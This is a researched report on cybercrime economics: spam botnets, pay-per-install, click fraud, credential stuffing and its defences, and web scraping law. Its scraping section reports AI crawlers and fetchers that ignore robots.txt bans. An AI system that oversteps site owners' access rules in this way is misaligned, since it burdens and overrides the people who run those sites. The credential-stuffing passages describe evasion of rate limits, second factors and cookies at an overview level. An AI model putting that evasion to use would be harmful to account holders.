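The 347.6 million messages led to 28 purchases, a conversion rate of one in 12.4 million. With so few sales, chance could have changed the rate considerably, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 19 million to one in 9 million. The rate comes from one campaign in one spring, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying it to other spam.

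At roughly $100 a sale, the 28 orders would have brought in about $2,800. The pharmacy's affiliate programme would have kept about half of that, leaving the spammer with about $1,400. Delivering the messages at the retail price of $80 per million would have cost about $28,000. To break even on those terms, a spammer needed 1.6 sales per million messages, 20 times Storm's rate. Even the top of the confidence interval for Storm's rate is far below that. Howard Carmack's reported rate, for a different product, was about 4,500 times Storm's.

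Storm's operators nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues favour the explanation that the people advertising the pharmacy also owned the botnet, so nobody was paying the retail price to send the spam. An extra million messages cost the owners almost nothing. Their main expense was writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guessed cost about as much as two or three good programmers.

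Some evidence besides the arithmetic supports this. Only a botnet's owner has a reason to run campaigns that enlarge it, and Storm's infection campaigns targeted almost exactly the same mix of email providers as the pharmacy campaign. Email addresses that Storm had copied from its victims' hard disks later turned up in the address lists for both. Neither pattern appeared in Storm's smaller campaigns, which may have been run for paying customers.

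Common ownership seems to be the best explanation, though this is an inference. The alternatives require large assumptions. Repeat orders would raise the value of each customer, but the average customer would have to order 20 times to cover the retail price of delivery. Spam sellers offered volume discounts, but the price would have had to fall below $4 per million messages.

The researchers' proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Across the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have taken in about $7,000 a day, or $9,500 on the days it was active. At the higher rate, it would have made about $3.5 million in sales over a full year, of which the spammers would have kept around half. That is a good income for a small gang, but far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM security specialist had attributed to Storm's spam.

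Selling the pills through spam was profitable only for someone who already had a botnet. A newcomer who rented one would have lost about 95 cents of every dollar spent on delivery. Because profits depended on sending email almost for free, Kanich and colleagues thought this kind of spam might be vulnerable to new defences.

### Buying infected computers

By 2010, a gang could build a botnet without infecting computers itself by hiring a pay-per-install service, which puts a customer's program on other people's computers for a fee. *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (Caballero, Grier and colleagues, 2011) studied four such services between August 2010 and February 2011. The researchers wrote programs that imitated the services' downloaders, and collected over a million copies of customers' malware from connections in 15 countries.

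The service usually relied on affiliates to infect computers, just as online pharmacies relied on affiliates to advertise. An affiliate might hide the downloader in a pirated program, or install it on a botnet they already owned to earn more from it. The downloader fetched and ran the customers' malware, and reported the affiliate's identity so that the service could pay them.

Prices were highest for the United States and Britain, at $100 to $180 per thousand, and lowest for the least popular countries, mostly in Asia, at $7 to $8. At least 12 of the 20 malware families that a security company listed as most common in the spring of 2010 used these services.

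Buying infected computers from a pay-per-install service was far cheaper than hiring someone to send infected postcards by email. At $80 per million messages and Storm's success rates, each new victim would have cost $14 to $21, while a pay-per-install service charged 10 to 18 cents for an American computer. Storm's infection campaigns, like its pharmacy spam, made financial sense only for an owner who could send messages almost for free.

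Buyers had reason to doubt the quality of the installations they paid for. A seller earned more by putting several customers' programs on the same computer, but each added program made the owner more likely to notice a problem and have the computer cleaned. Caballero and colleagues never saw a service try to give one customer exclusive use. They also found signs that some affiliates bought installations from the same service they sold to, apparently to profit from differences in price. Customers disguised their programs again every 11 days on average to avoid detection by antivirus companies.

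At these prices a gang could replace a lost botnet quickly. Installing malware on 182,800 computers, as many as Torpig had, would have cost at most $33,000, even in the most expensive countries. In the ten days of the takeover, Torpig collected logins for 8,310 accounts at banks and other financial companies and 1,660 payment card numbers. Stone-Gross's team valued this data at between $83,000 and $8.3 million.

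The range is so wide because the estimate used prices from a report by the security company Symantec, which valued a stolen bank account at $10 to $1,000. The estimate also assumes that Torpig's operators could sell everything they stole. Even so, the lowest figure would have bought two new botnets of the same size.

### Fake clicks

Advertising fraud let botnet owners earn money without finding gullible customers. When someone clicks an advertisement on a website, the advertiser pays the company that placed it, and a share goes to the website's owner. For search advertisements, that share was typically 70%. A fraudster can therefore set up a website, or supply visitors to someone else's, and have infected computers click the advertisements. The payment often passes through several intermediaries, each of which sees only the next one, so the advertiser may never learn where the click came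 from.

ZeroAccess was one of the largest botnets in this business, with an estimated 1.9 million infected computers in August 2013. Its operators had earlier made money from fake antivirus software. Like Storm, it had a peer-to-peer network, which its operators used to distribute software to the infected machines. The clicking programs received instructions from separate central servers.

*Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) describes two of these programs. One opened a browser window hidden from the computer's owner, visited a list of websites and clicked their advertisements. The other waited until the owner searched for something and clicked a result, then sent the browser to an advertiser's site instead.

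The second program countered a defence called smart pricing. Advertising networks track how often each website's visitors go on to buy something, and they pay less for clicks from sites whose visitors rarely do. If 10 of a site's 100 visitors buy and a fraudster adds 100 fake clicks, the buying rate falls from 10% to 5%. The price of each click also halves, so the fraudster gains nothing. A hijacked search, however, brings in a real person who was looking for something related and might buy it. In the researchers' data, sources that used more hijacking had somewhat more buyers.

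Pearce and colleagues estimated the scale of the fraud using Microsoft's attempt to shut down the clicking programs in December 2013. They looked for traffic sellers whose clicks dropped when the control servers went offline and rose again when the operators sent out a new program. They identified 54 such sellers with high confidence and extrapolated that advertisers were losing around $100,000 a day to about a million fraudulent clicks. They call this estimate coarse, but it is close to an earlier one of $2.7 million a month.

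This figure measures what advertisers lost, and the botnet's operators received less. Spread over 1.9 million computers, the loss comes to about five cents per computer per day, of which websites and intermediaries would have received less than four. If the operators kept all of that share, a computer bought for 18 cents would pay for itself in about five days, or ten if they kept half. This is a rough estimate, because clicks and computers in poorer countries are both worth less.

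The operators of Methbot used rented servers instead of a botnet. MediaPost's *'Methbot' Digital Ad Fraudster Gets 10-Year Prison Term* reports that they had 2,000 of these servers and leased 765,000 Internet addresses. They then faked viewers watching video advertisements on fake copies of well-known publishers' websites. TechRadar reports roughly 6,000 imitated sites and, at the peak, 300 million faked video views a day. A second operation, 3ve, combined rented servers with 1.7 million infected Windows devices.

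Court cases can give firmer figures for botnet earnings than most research can. The U.S. Department of Justice said Methbot's organiser, Aleksandr Zhukov, and his partners stole more than $7 million, and the court ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?* reports that an earlier US indictment alleged Methbot and 3ve together took more than $35 million. That would leave roughly $28 million for 3ve, or about $16 for each infected device, though some of the money came from the rented servers.

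MediaPost also reports that Methbot sold $3 million to $5 million worth of advertising a day. At that rate the gang would have reached the $7 million from the court case in about two days, yet it operated for around two years. Dividing the daily figure by 300 million views gives $10 to $17 per thousand, a plausible price for video advertising. The daily figure is probably Methbot's peak capacity multiplied by a market price, which makes it a poor measure of what the gang collected.

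## How often does credential stuffing work, and what stops it?

Torpig's operators stole passwords from the computers where people typed them. Credential stuffing needs only a reused password that another website has leaked, so the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer.

### From a leaked list to an opened account

The *2018 Credential Spill Report* (2018) by Shape Security, which sold protection against credential stuffing, lists 51 organisations whose users' logins were reported leaked in 2017. The leaks exposed 2.3 billion username and password pairs, 2 billion of them from Yahoo. Web forums leaked most often, partly because volunteers run many of them on old software. MrExcel, a spreadsheet help forum, lost nearly 400,000 logins through a flaw that was already public.

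A new list of stolen credentials is most valuable while few people have it. The thieves use it themselves or sell it to associates, then offer it more widely, and eventually someone posts it for free. In 2017, an average of 15 months passed between a theft and the first public report. Half the leaks came to light within four months, but a few took much longer and raised the average, including one from a social network for mothers that took almost seven years.

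Other passwords come from infostealers, malware that copies the logins saved on a computer. Traders merge all these sources into large lists of username and password pairs. *16 billion credentials exposed* (Yee, 2025) describes a collection of more than 16 billion records from infostealers and older leaks.

A program then tries the pairs on other websites, usually only once per account. This separates credential stuffing from password guessing. A brute-force attack tries many passwords on one account, as Stripe's *Credential stuffing* explains, while "password spraying" tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Mirai guessed passwords, trying up to ten factory-set logins on each camera. A website can stop brute force by locking an account after five wrong passwords, but a single attempt per account doesn't trigger the lock.

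Websites also limit attempts from each Internet address, so operators spread them out. Akamai's *Credential Stuffing Attacks* (2018) describes a week at a North American credit union whose customers logged in 4.2 million times. Three botnets were attacking it:

| Attempts in the week | Addresses used | How easy it was to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 94,296 | 2 | Easy for anyone who read the log |
| 190,487 | more than 10,000 | A sudden surge that set off the alarm |
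| 5,286 | 1,500 | About one attempt every two minutes |

Each address in the smallest attack tried to log in only about once every two days. The credit union found that botnet only because the surge had prompted it to look. Operators of such botnets can use the same addresses against other websites between attempts, so a low rate at one site doesn't mean the operation is small.

When a login works, the operator can spend the loyalty points, order goods with the stored card or sell the account. SecurityBrief's report on Akamai's 2019 research gives account prices as low as $3.25. Sellers replaced accounts that didn't work, because companies had become quick to close hijacked ones.

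### How many attempts are there?

Akamai, which carries traffic for many large websites, published counts of credential stuffing attempts between 2017 and 2021. The earliest count, reported in Wccftech's *43% of All Login Attempts Made Online Are Actually Hackers*, includes some password guessing. The 2018 figures come from Akamai (2018) and Akamai's *Retail Attacks and API Traffic Report* (2019). The totals that run into 2019 come from Akamai's *Media Under Assault*, SecurityWeek and SoS-VO's *Credential Stuffing Reaches 193 Billion Login Attempts Annually*. Some of the periods overlap. The last column shows the monthly average for each total.

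| Period | Attempts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 3.6 billion | 3.6 billion |
| January–April 2018 | about 12.8 billion | 3.2 billion |
| May–June 2018 | 8.3 billion | 4.2 billion |
| May–December 2018 | nearly 28 billion | 3.5 billion |
| January 2018–June 2019 | over 61 billion | 3.4 billion |
| December 2017–November 2019 | 85.4 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 2019 | 47 billion | 3.9 billion |
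| 2020 | 193 billion | 16.1 billion |

The volume of credential stuffing hardly changed for two years. Akamai reported a 30% rise in early summer 2018, but the average for the rest of that year was back to about 3.3 billion attempts a month.

Akamai's original announcement, *Financial Services Continues Getting Bombarded with Credential Stuffing and Web Application Attacks* (2021), gives the 193 billion figure for 2020, though later articles attach it to various years. The 2020 total was four times the 2019 total, but SoS-VO notes that part of the increase came from new customers and better detection. The size of that part is unspecified, so nobody outside Akamai can tell how much the attacks themselves grew.

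Khalil (2026), in *Credential Stuffing Statistics 2026*, mistakenly reports that Akamai counted 26 billion credential-stuffing attempts a month in 2024. The figure comes from Akamai's *Digital Fortresses Under Siege* (2024), where it is the monthly number of attacks on web applications and on the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. These attacks are requests with a malicious payload, such as database commands typed into a search box. Akamai counts them separately from credential stuffing, and in 2020 it recorded 6.3 billion web application attacks and the 193 billion stuffing attempts. The 2024 figure therefore can't show that credential stuffing has grown since 2018. DataDome's customers saw no growth in credential stuffing in the year to June 2026.

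Langlois (2025), in *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing*, analysed two years of records from single sign-on providers, which handle logins for other organisations. Credential stuffing made up 19% of login attempts on the median day and 44% on the worst day. The share was 25% at large companies and 12% at small ones.

Okta, which sells login services, reported a higher share. It counted almost 10 billion attempts in the first 90 days of 2022, or 34% of all login traffic, according to Information Security Buzz. Okta's figure is a share of the total, so a few very large attacks can raise it, whereas they would barely move a median. The share was 80% in retail but below 10% in most industries. Shape Security had put it at 80–90% for online retailers in 2018. Online shops attract attackers because they store customers' card details, and their customers log in only occasionally,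 so the attempts make up more of the traffic.

### What share of attempts succeed?

The usual estimate of credential stuffing's success rate is between 0.1% and 2%. Khalil credits the range to two security companies, Imperva and Wiz, but gives no sample size or measurement method. In its 2018 report, Akamai says that attacks find "a fraction of a percentage of vulnerable accounts", but it doesn't give a count either.

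Google provided better evidence in 2017, when its researchers checked passwords leaked from other companies against Google accounts. About 12% of the leaked records had a Gmail address as the username, and 7% of those passwords also worked on the matching Google account. Trying the whole collection on Google would therefore have produced the right password for about 0.84% of the records, before any further defence.

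The success rate also varies by website, because it is roughly the share of people on the list who have an account there, multiplied by the share of those who use the same password. A small shop has far fewer users than Gmail. If only one person in a thousand on the list had an account at the shop, the same 7% reuse would give a success rate of 0.007%, 120 times lower than Gmail's. A fresh list also works better than one whose victims have had years to change their passwords. A range of 0.1% to 2% is plausible for a popular service and a reasonably good list, but much too high for many other attacks.

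Some published success rates also contain arithmetic errors. *The Real Economics of Credential Stuffing*, by myNetWatchman, a company that sells password screening, describes 773 million attempts against a streaming service in a year. Nearly 2 million succeeded, which the page gives as a rate of 0.0025%. The correct rate is about 0.26%, roughly 100 times higher. Somebody probably added a percent sign to the decimal fraction without converting it to a percentage.

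myNetWatchman gives two different figures for the highest rate it has seen. One page says 0.025%, and *Is Your Business a Target for Credential Stuffing?* says 0.25%, which fits the streaming case. The counts come from *The Economics of Credential Stuffing Attacks and Account Takeover Fraud*, a report the company provides in exchange for contact details. The 0.26% rate is an example, not an average, because the counts are one vendor's figures for one victim.

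A rate that low can still be profitable. myNetWatchman says a campaign costs around $300 and breaks even at a success rate of 0.006% if each account yields $50, which works out to 100,000 attempts at 0.3 cents each. If the operator sells each account for $3.25, the break-even rate rises to 0.09%. At that price, a 0.26% success rate would open 260 accounts and bring in $845, while a 0.007% rate would open seven and lose almost all the money spent, unless those accounts held something valuable.

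The bot-detection company Kasada infiltrated 22 credential-stuffing groups and reported that they had attacked 1,027 large organisations and taken 6.2 million accounts, or about 280,000 per group (*2025 Account Takeover Attack Trends Report*, 2025). These figures don't give a success rate because they don't include the number of attempts. At $3.25 each, the average group's accounts would have been worth over $900,000.

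### Fourteen thousand accounts at 23andMe

Breaking into one account can expose other people who never reused a password. 23andMe, a DNA testing company, let customers find genetic relatives among its other customers. From April to September 2023, attackers used leaked passwords to break into about 14,000 of its 14 million accounts, or 0.1%.

Customers who had joined the relative-finding feature could see the profiles of people who shared some of their DNA. The attackers copied the information visible from each account they broke into, and so obtained data on 6.9 million people, or roughly 490 per account. About 5.5 million of them had profiles in the relative-finding feature, and the other 1.4 million had shared family-tree information. The data included names, ancestry estimates and predicted family relationships.

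A 23andMe customer with a unique password could still have data exposed through a distant cousin's account if the cousin's password was weak. The company had offered a second login step but did not require it until November 2023, after the attackers had put the data up for sale.

The case also shows that the success rate can understate the harm. The attackers opened only 0.1% of accounts but reached data on about half of the company's customers.

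### Checking passwords against leaks

The share of breaches that began with compromised logins fell from 22% in the 2025 edition of Verizon's annual breach report (Langlois) to 13% in the 2026 edition (Insurance Journal, 2026). The fall may not reflect better login defences, because Verizon had moved some cases into a new category, according to Veritispottr (2026), a small-business security blog. The figures also include passwords stolen by phishing, in which a fake message or website tricks someone into typing a password. Studies of particular defences are better evidence of what works.

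One defence is to warn people whose passwords have leaked. In *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing with Password Breach Alerting* (2019), Kurt Thomas and colleagues at Google tested this with a browser extension that checked logins against a database of over 4 billion leaked username and password pairs.

The extension did this without revealing users' passwords to Google. It scrambled the username and password and encrypted the result with a key that stayed on the user's computer. It then sent Google the encrypted result and a short fragment of the scrambled username. Google returned encrypted copies of all the leaked entries that shared the fragment, and the extension looked for a match on the user's computer.

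Nearly 670,000 people used the extension for 21 million logins, and 1.5% of those logins involved a leaked username and password. Users changed their password after about 26% of the warnings, and the new password was usually at least as strong as the old one. A website that requires a new password before the next login doesn't depend on users to act on a warning.

Cloudflare's figure is far higher than Google's 1.5%. *Password reuse is rampant*, by Radwan and Zejnilovic, reports that 41% of successful human logins on sites using Cloudflare's free plan between September and November 2024 involved a leaked password. Khalil misreports this as 41% of all login attempts. The main reason for the gap is probably that Cloudflare looked for the password alone, while Google looked for the username and password together. If a stranger's leaked password was "sunshine1", Cloudflare counts logins by everyone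 else who uses "sunshine1", even though a stuffing list wouldn't pair it with their usernames. Cloudflare also had a larger database, and the people in Google's sample, who had installed a security extension, may be more careful than most.

Cloudflare's measure of success is also doubtful. Radwan and Zejnilovic report that 76% of login attempts with leaked passwords on WordPress sites succeeded, but they count a login as successful if the server returns the code "200 OK", which means only that it handled the request. WordPress's standard login page returns "200 OK" after a wrong password, because it displays the form again, and redirects the visitor after a correct one. Many of the logins counted as successful may therefore have failed, so the 76% isn't a reliable success rate for credential stuffing.

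Langlois also found heavy password reuse, in data from 14,742 devices infected with infostealers, malware that steals saved passwords. On a typical device, only 49% of the saved passwords were distinct. People who catch such malware may be less careful than average.

Companies that screen passwords report large benefits. myNetWatchman says one retailer cut successful account takeovers from 532,000 to under 49,000, a fall of 91%. On its page, the company doesn't say whether the retailer introduced other defences at the same time or whether the number of attacks changed. Screening can't detect stolen passwords while the thieves are keeping the leak to themselves, which is when the list is most valuable.

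### Login challenges and second factors

A second factor is something a user must provide besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Some websites require one at every login. Others use login challenges, which appear only when a login looks suspicious, such as when it comes from a new device in another country.

In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Periwinkle Doerfler and colleagues measured how well login challenges stopped over 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Challenges that required the owner's phone or another device stopped all the automated attempts and over 94% of the phishing attempts. Questions about things the owner should know stopped 73% of the automated attempts and as few as 10% of the phishing attempts. A phisher can ask the victim for the answer, while a bot working through a list of stolen logins usually has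 only the password.

These are the strongest results for any defence against credential stuffing, though they come from Google's study of its own system. They cover only login attempts that Google had already found suspicious. An attacker whose login looked normal faced no challenge.

Challenges also stop legitimate users. In a sample of 1.2 million users, 52% failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time. A shop may lose a sale when a customer can't find their phone, so it has a reason to challenge fewer people. In a 2017 survey commissioned by Akamai, 70% of respondents thought tools against credential stuffing made websites worse for legitimate users.

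Attackers have adapted to second factors where an account is valuable enough to justify the effort. Okta's service recorded nearly 113 million attempts, successful or not, to get past second factors in early 2022, according to Information Security Buzz. The $300 campaign that myNetWatchman describes includes a kit for doing this. One common method is a fake login page that passes the victim's password and code to the real site while the code is still valid. With this method, the attacker again has to persuade people one at a time to visit the page.

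Bot detection tries to block the login attempt whether or not the password is right. Akamai (2018) says its product cut account takeovers at one large financial company from over 8,000 a month to between one and three, and fraud losses from more than $100,000 a day to $1,000–2,000. That works out to about $375 per takeover before and at least $10,000 after, so most of the remaining losses probably came from other kinds of fraud or from takeovers the company didn't detect.

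Kasada (2025) reports that 85% of the companies targeted by the 22 groups it studied already had bot detection. This shows that detection isn't sufficient, but it is little evidence of how much detection helps. If 85% of all large companies have it, groups choosing targets at random would produce the same figure.

### Passkeys and stolen cookies

A passkey replaces the password that credential stuffing depends on. When someone creates one, their device generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key, and gives the website the public one. At each login, the website sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A thief who copies the website's database gets only public keys, which can't sign anything. Each passkey also works only at the web address it was made for, so a fake login page can't collect a usable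 signature.

Most people still have passwords as well. In October 2025, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, reported that 36% of accounts at a group of large companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a passkey, and 26% of logins used one. These companies had promoted passkeys for years, so the share across all websites was probably lower. An account with a passkey is still open to credential stuffing if it accepts its old password or can be recovered through a badly protected email account.

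Passkeys and second factors protect the login, but a thief can get around them by stealing a session cookie. This is a long string of characters that a website gives the browser after login to identify the user on later visits. An infostealer can copy the cookie along with any saved passwords. A thief who loads the cookie into another browser may appear to be already logged in, so the website doesn't ask for a password or code. Veza, a company that sells access controls, describes markets that trade in such cookies. Websites can limit the damage by making cookies expire quickly or asking for the passkey again before a payment, though this is somewhat inconvenient for users.

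Stealing cookies in bulk is harder, because someone has to infect each victim's computer. ASIS International reports that Verizon's researchers found more than 1,000 stolen logins a day for sale on markets for infostealer data, at an average of $10. At 0.3 cents an attempt and a success rate of 0.26%, credential stuffing costs about $1.15 for each account it breaks into. These prices come from different sources, and one purchase may include logins for several websites. If the prices are roughly right, an attacker who has to buy fresh infostealer data instead of trying old passwords pays almost nine times as much per account.

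## How does large-scale scraping work, and what limits it?

Most of the pages a scraper copies are open to anyone, so it usually needs only a web address, whereas a credential-stuffing bot needs a working password. Nearly every scraping attempt can therefore succeed, and the operator's main concerns are the cost of collecting each page and what the site's owner can do to stop it.

### Three ways to collect data

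The simplest scrapers request a page's HTML, copy out the parts they want and follow the links to more pages. They don't display the page or run its scripts, so one cheap computer can collect a great many pages. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, attribute this method's popularity for bulk collection to its low computing and hosting costs. These scrapers fail on sites that send a nearly empty page and rely on scripts in the visitor's browser to fill it in.

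For those sites, an operator can write a program that drives a real browser, which runs the scripts and lets the program scroll, click and fill in forms. This takes more computing power and usually more data, because the browser also loads pictures and fonts. If residential proxies charge $4 per gigabyte, downloading a thousand raw pages of 100 kilobytes each costs 40 cents in proxy fees. Loading a thousand pages in a browser, at 2.5 megabytes each, costs $10.

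The third method is to use a service's own data interface, through which programs request data and receive it in a fixed format. This is the easiest method for the collector, but the service sets the price and the limits. Google charges $5 per 1,000 searches through one such interface and allows at most 10,000 a day, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Google has closed this interface to new customers and will shut it down on 1 January 2027. SerpApi, which scrapes and resells Google's results, charges about $9 to $25 per 1,000, and its customers pay more because they want volumes that Google won't sell them.

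Scrapers that read web pages also need regular repairs. A script might find a product's price by looking for text that the site's designers labelled "price". If they rename the label, the script finds nothing. If they add a crossed-out old price above the new one, the script may collect the wrong number without anyone noticing. A company that scrapes 500 shops, each redesigned once a year, has to fix more than one script a day on average. Data interfaces change less often because the service's own customers depend on them.

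### A voluntary file

Since 1994, website owners have been able to publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages bots should avoid, though it can't block bots that ignore it. The file can set different rules for different bots, based on the names the bots report. For example, an owner can let Google's crawler read everything, ask other bots to stay out of one folder, and ask all bots to wait 30 seconds between pages.

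Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy university website. They used the site's normal robots.txt file and then three stricter versions, each for two weeks. The first stricter version specified a 30-second delay between pages, the second allowed most bots into only one folder, and the third banned most bots from the whole site. The table shows how far the bots complied, with each bot weighted by its number of requests.

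| Kind of bot | 30-second delay | One folder only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants fetching pages for users | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI training crawlers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search-marketing crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Automated browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all nine categories | 62% | 31% | 26% |

The first column makes bots look more obedient than they were, because many already waited 30 seconds between pages before the rule existed. The last column may make them look less obedient than they were, because the researchers dropped bots that made fewer than five requests, which would often have excluded crawlers that read the ban and left. Some of the violations also came from impostors using a well-behaved crawler's name.

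Companies differed widely in how well their crawlers obeyed robots.txt. Under the total ban, the bots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon requested nothing except the file itself. Apple promises that its crawler respects the file, but the crawler scored only 4%. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes no such promise, and its crawler scored 3%. In an earlier and much smaller test, *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), six of the seven AI crawlers that visited obeyed the file, and ByteDance's did not.

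There is no good measurement of compliance from before AI crawlers appeared. Kim and colleagues describe theirs as the first large-scale study. The closest thing to trend data comes from TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI bots. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests went to forbidden pages in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share.

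Owners' rules have changed more clearly. Researchers who tracked the files over time found that restrictions tightened after ChatGPT's release. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that by 2026, 12.7% of leading sites banned AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% blocked all bots. The second figure seems too high, because few owners would give up their place in search results. Zyte, which sells scraping services, may be counting files that exempt search engines.

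AI companies now disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user's question prompts the visit. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity say it may not, because a person asked for the page, while Anthropic says its bots always obey the file. ChatGPT's page fetcher fully obeyed the total ban in Kim's test in spring 2025, but that December OpenAI removed its promise that the fetcher would obey the file. In the first half of 2026, the fetcher reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in their files, according to TollBit figures in PPC Land (2026).

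### Half a billion phone numbers

Scraping can do serious harm even when each piece of data is visible to somebody. Facebook's contact importer let people upload their phone's address book to see which numbers belonged to Facebook users. Between January 2018 and September 2019, scrapers uploaded long runs of made-up numbers. When a number matched an account, they could add the owner's name and other profile details to it. Phone numbers are easy to guess in bulk because a mobile prefix followed by seven digits allows only ten million combinations.

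Hiding the number on a profile didn't stop others from looking up the user by number, because a separate setting controlled those lookups. CPO Magazine reports that this setting defaulted to "everyone", and that for part of the period users couldn't change it to "only me".

Facebook changed the importer in 2019 to stop software from imitating its app and uploading large sets of phone numbers, but scrapers had already copied the data. It appeared online in April 2021 and covered about 533 million people in 106 countries. In Facebook's public response, *The Facts on News Reports About Facebook Data*, Clark (2021) stressed that the data came from scraping, not hacking. The distinction matters legally, but it doesn't change the risk of fraudulent calls for people whose names and numbers are now public.

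Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €265 million in November 2022 and ordered it to change its practices. *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset* (2022) found that Meta had broken the European rule that services must build in data protection and make it the default. The fine works out to about 50 cents per person affected. Meta appealed, and Irish law doesn't allow the commission to collect a fine during an appeal. In April 2026 the commission's *Fines* register still listed the case as pending and showed that the commission had collected about €20 million of the €4 billion in fines it had imposed.

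Private claims could cost Meta more than the Irish fine. JURIST's *German top court says Facebook users can claim damages* (2024) reports that Germany's highest civil court ruled in November 2024 that affected users may claim damages. The court suggested around €100 for loss of control over their data alone, according to heise online. Three million such awards would exceed the fine, though few people are likely to sue for €100.

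### What American courts have decided

European regulators punished the company that failed to protect the data. In the United States, the best-known cases are between websites and scrapers.

hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ sued. LinkedIn relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that forbids using a computer "without authorization". A federal appeals court sided with hiQ in 2019, and again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider. It reasoned that the law probably applies to pages behind a barrier such as a password, and not to pages that anyone can open.

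This was a preliminary ruling on one law, and hiQ lost the wider dispute. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and through contractors who used fake accounts. Some of hiQ's defences remained for trial, but the companies settled the next month. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

Meta v. Bright Data tested whether Bright Data, which sells scraped data and proxy access, broke Meta's contract terms by collecting public information from Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled that the terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out, and that Meta had no adequate evidence of logged-in scraping. Meta dropped the case a month later. The decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so a site with different terms might win. It also does not protect anyone who scrapes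 while logged in.

Companies have since tried copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi under this section for getting past SearchGuard, Google's anti-bot system. In July 2026 the judge permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary search results, because links and short extracts are not copyrighted works that SearchGuard could protect. In November the judge dismissed a narrower claim over content that Google licenses from others, but gave Google until 30 November to amend it.

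According to Novaknown, the court did agree with Google that disguising browsers, rotating addresses and solving CAPTCHAs can count as bypassing an access control. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that the judge did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful. A newspaper that owns its articles would not have Google's difficulty showing that its access controls protect copyrighted work with the owner's permission.

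The figures in the case are hard to reconcile. Google says SerpApi sends hundreds of millions of queries a day. At $9 per 1,000, even 200 million a day would bring in over $650 million a year, but Novaknown puts SerpApi's revenue at "a few million dollars". Discounts for large customers are unlikely to explain so large a gap. SerpApi may send many queries for each result it sells, or one of the figures may be wrong.

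Reddit has done better so far with a related claim that SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity took Reddit posts from Google's results. On 31 July 2026 a judge in Manhattan mostly declined to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The surviving claims can proceed, but the court hasn't decided whether they are right. American law on scraping search results therefore remains unsettled, and a scraper faces the least legal risk if it stays logged out and copies only facts.

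### What AI changed

Scrapers used to collect data mostly for search engines, price comparison and marketing. AI companies want text of almost any kind, for both training and retrieval. Training a language model takes an enormous collection of pages, which the company can gather in advance. Retrieval fetches current pages to answer a particular question, so demand grows with the number of questions people ask. Training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while retrieval rose by about 33%, according to TollBit figures in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

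A few companies account for much of the traffic. DataDome, a bot-detection firm, recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI crawlers and agents in the third quarter of 2026. Two Meta crawlers made 12.4 billion of them, or 49.7%, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. Spread evenly over DataDome's 75,000 customer sites, that would be about 1,800 requests a day per site from Meta alone, compared with the 1,235 a day that the empty decoy sites of 2020 received from all bots.

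In September, the Meta crawler that indexes pages for AI answers overtook Meta's other crawler. DataDome's figures cover only its customers, so Meta's share may differ elsewhere.

AI crawlers are still a small part of all bot traffic on some networks. Akamai's *AI Bots Threaten the Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reports that their traffic rose 300% in a year but made up only about 1% of bot traffic. That 300% figure is probably the source of the rise in *all* bot traffic that Muncaster attributed to Akamai.

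Scraping can still put a severe load on an individual site. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, including nearly 10 in a single day. The bandwidth cost more than $5,000. When Read the Docs blocked AI crawlers, its daily traffic fell by three quarters.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. Popular pages are cheap to deliver because Wikimedia keeps copies in data centres near its readers. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which cost more because they have to come from the main data centres.

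Crawlers that index pages for search can burden websites just as much. Kim's team monitored 36 university websites and found that two of these crawlers together made 31% of visits. One was Apple's, which helps Siri answer questions, and the other belonged to the Chinese search engine Yisou.

Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit (Conroy, *Making AI search smarter*). The site's owner pays to answer these unnecessary requests, each of which costs the AI company little.

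### Who should pay for crawling?

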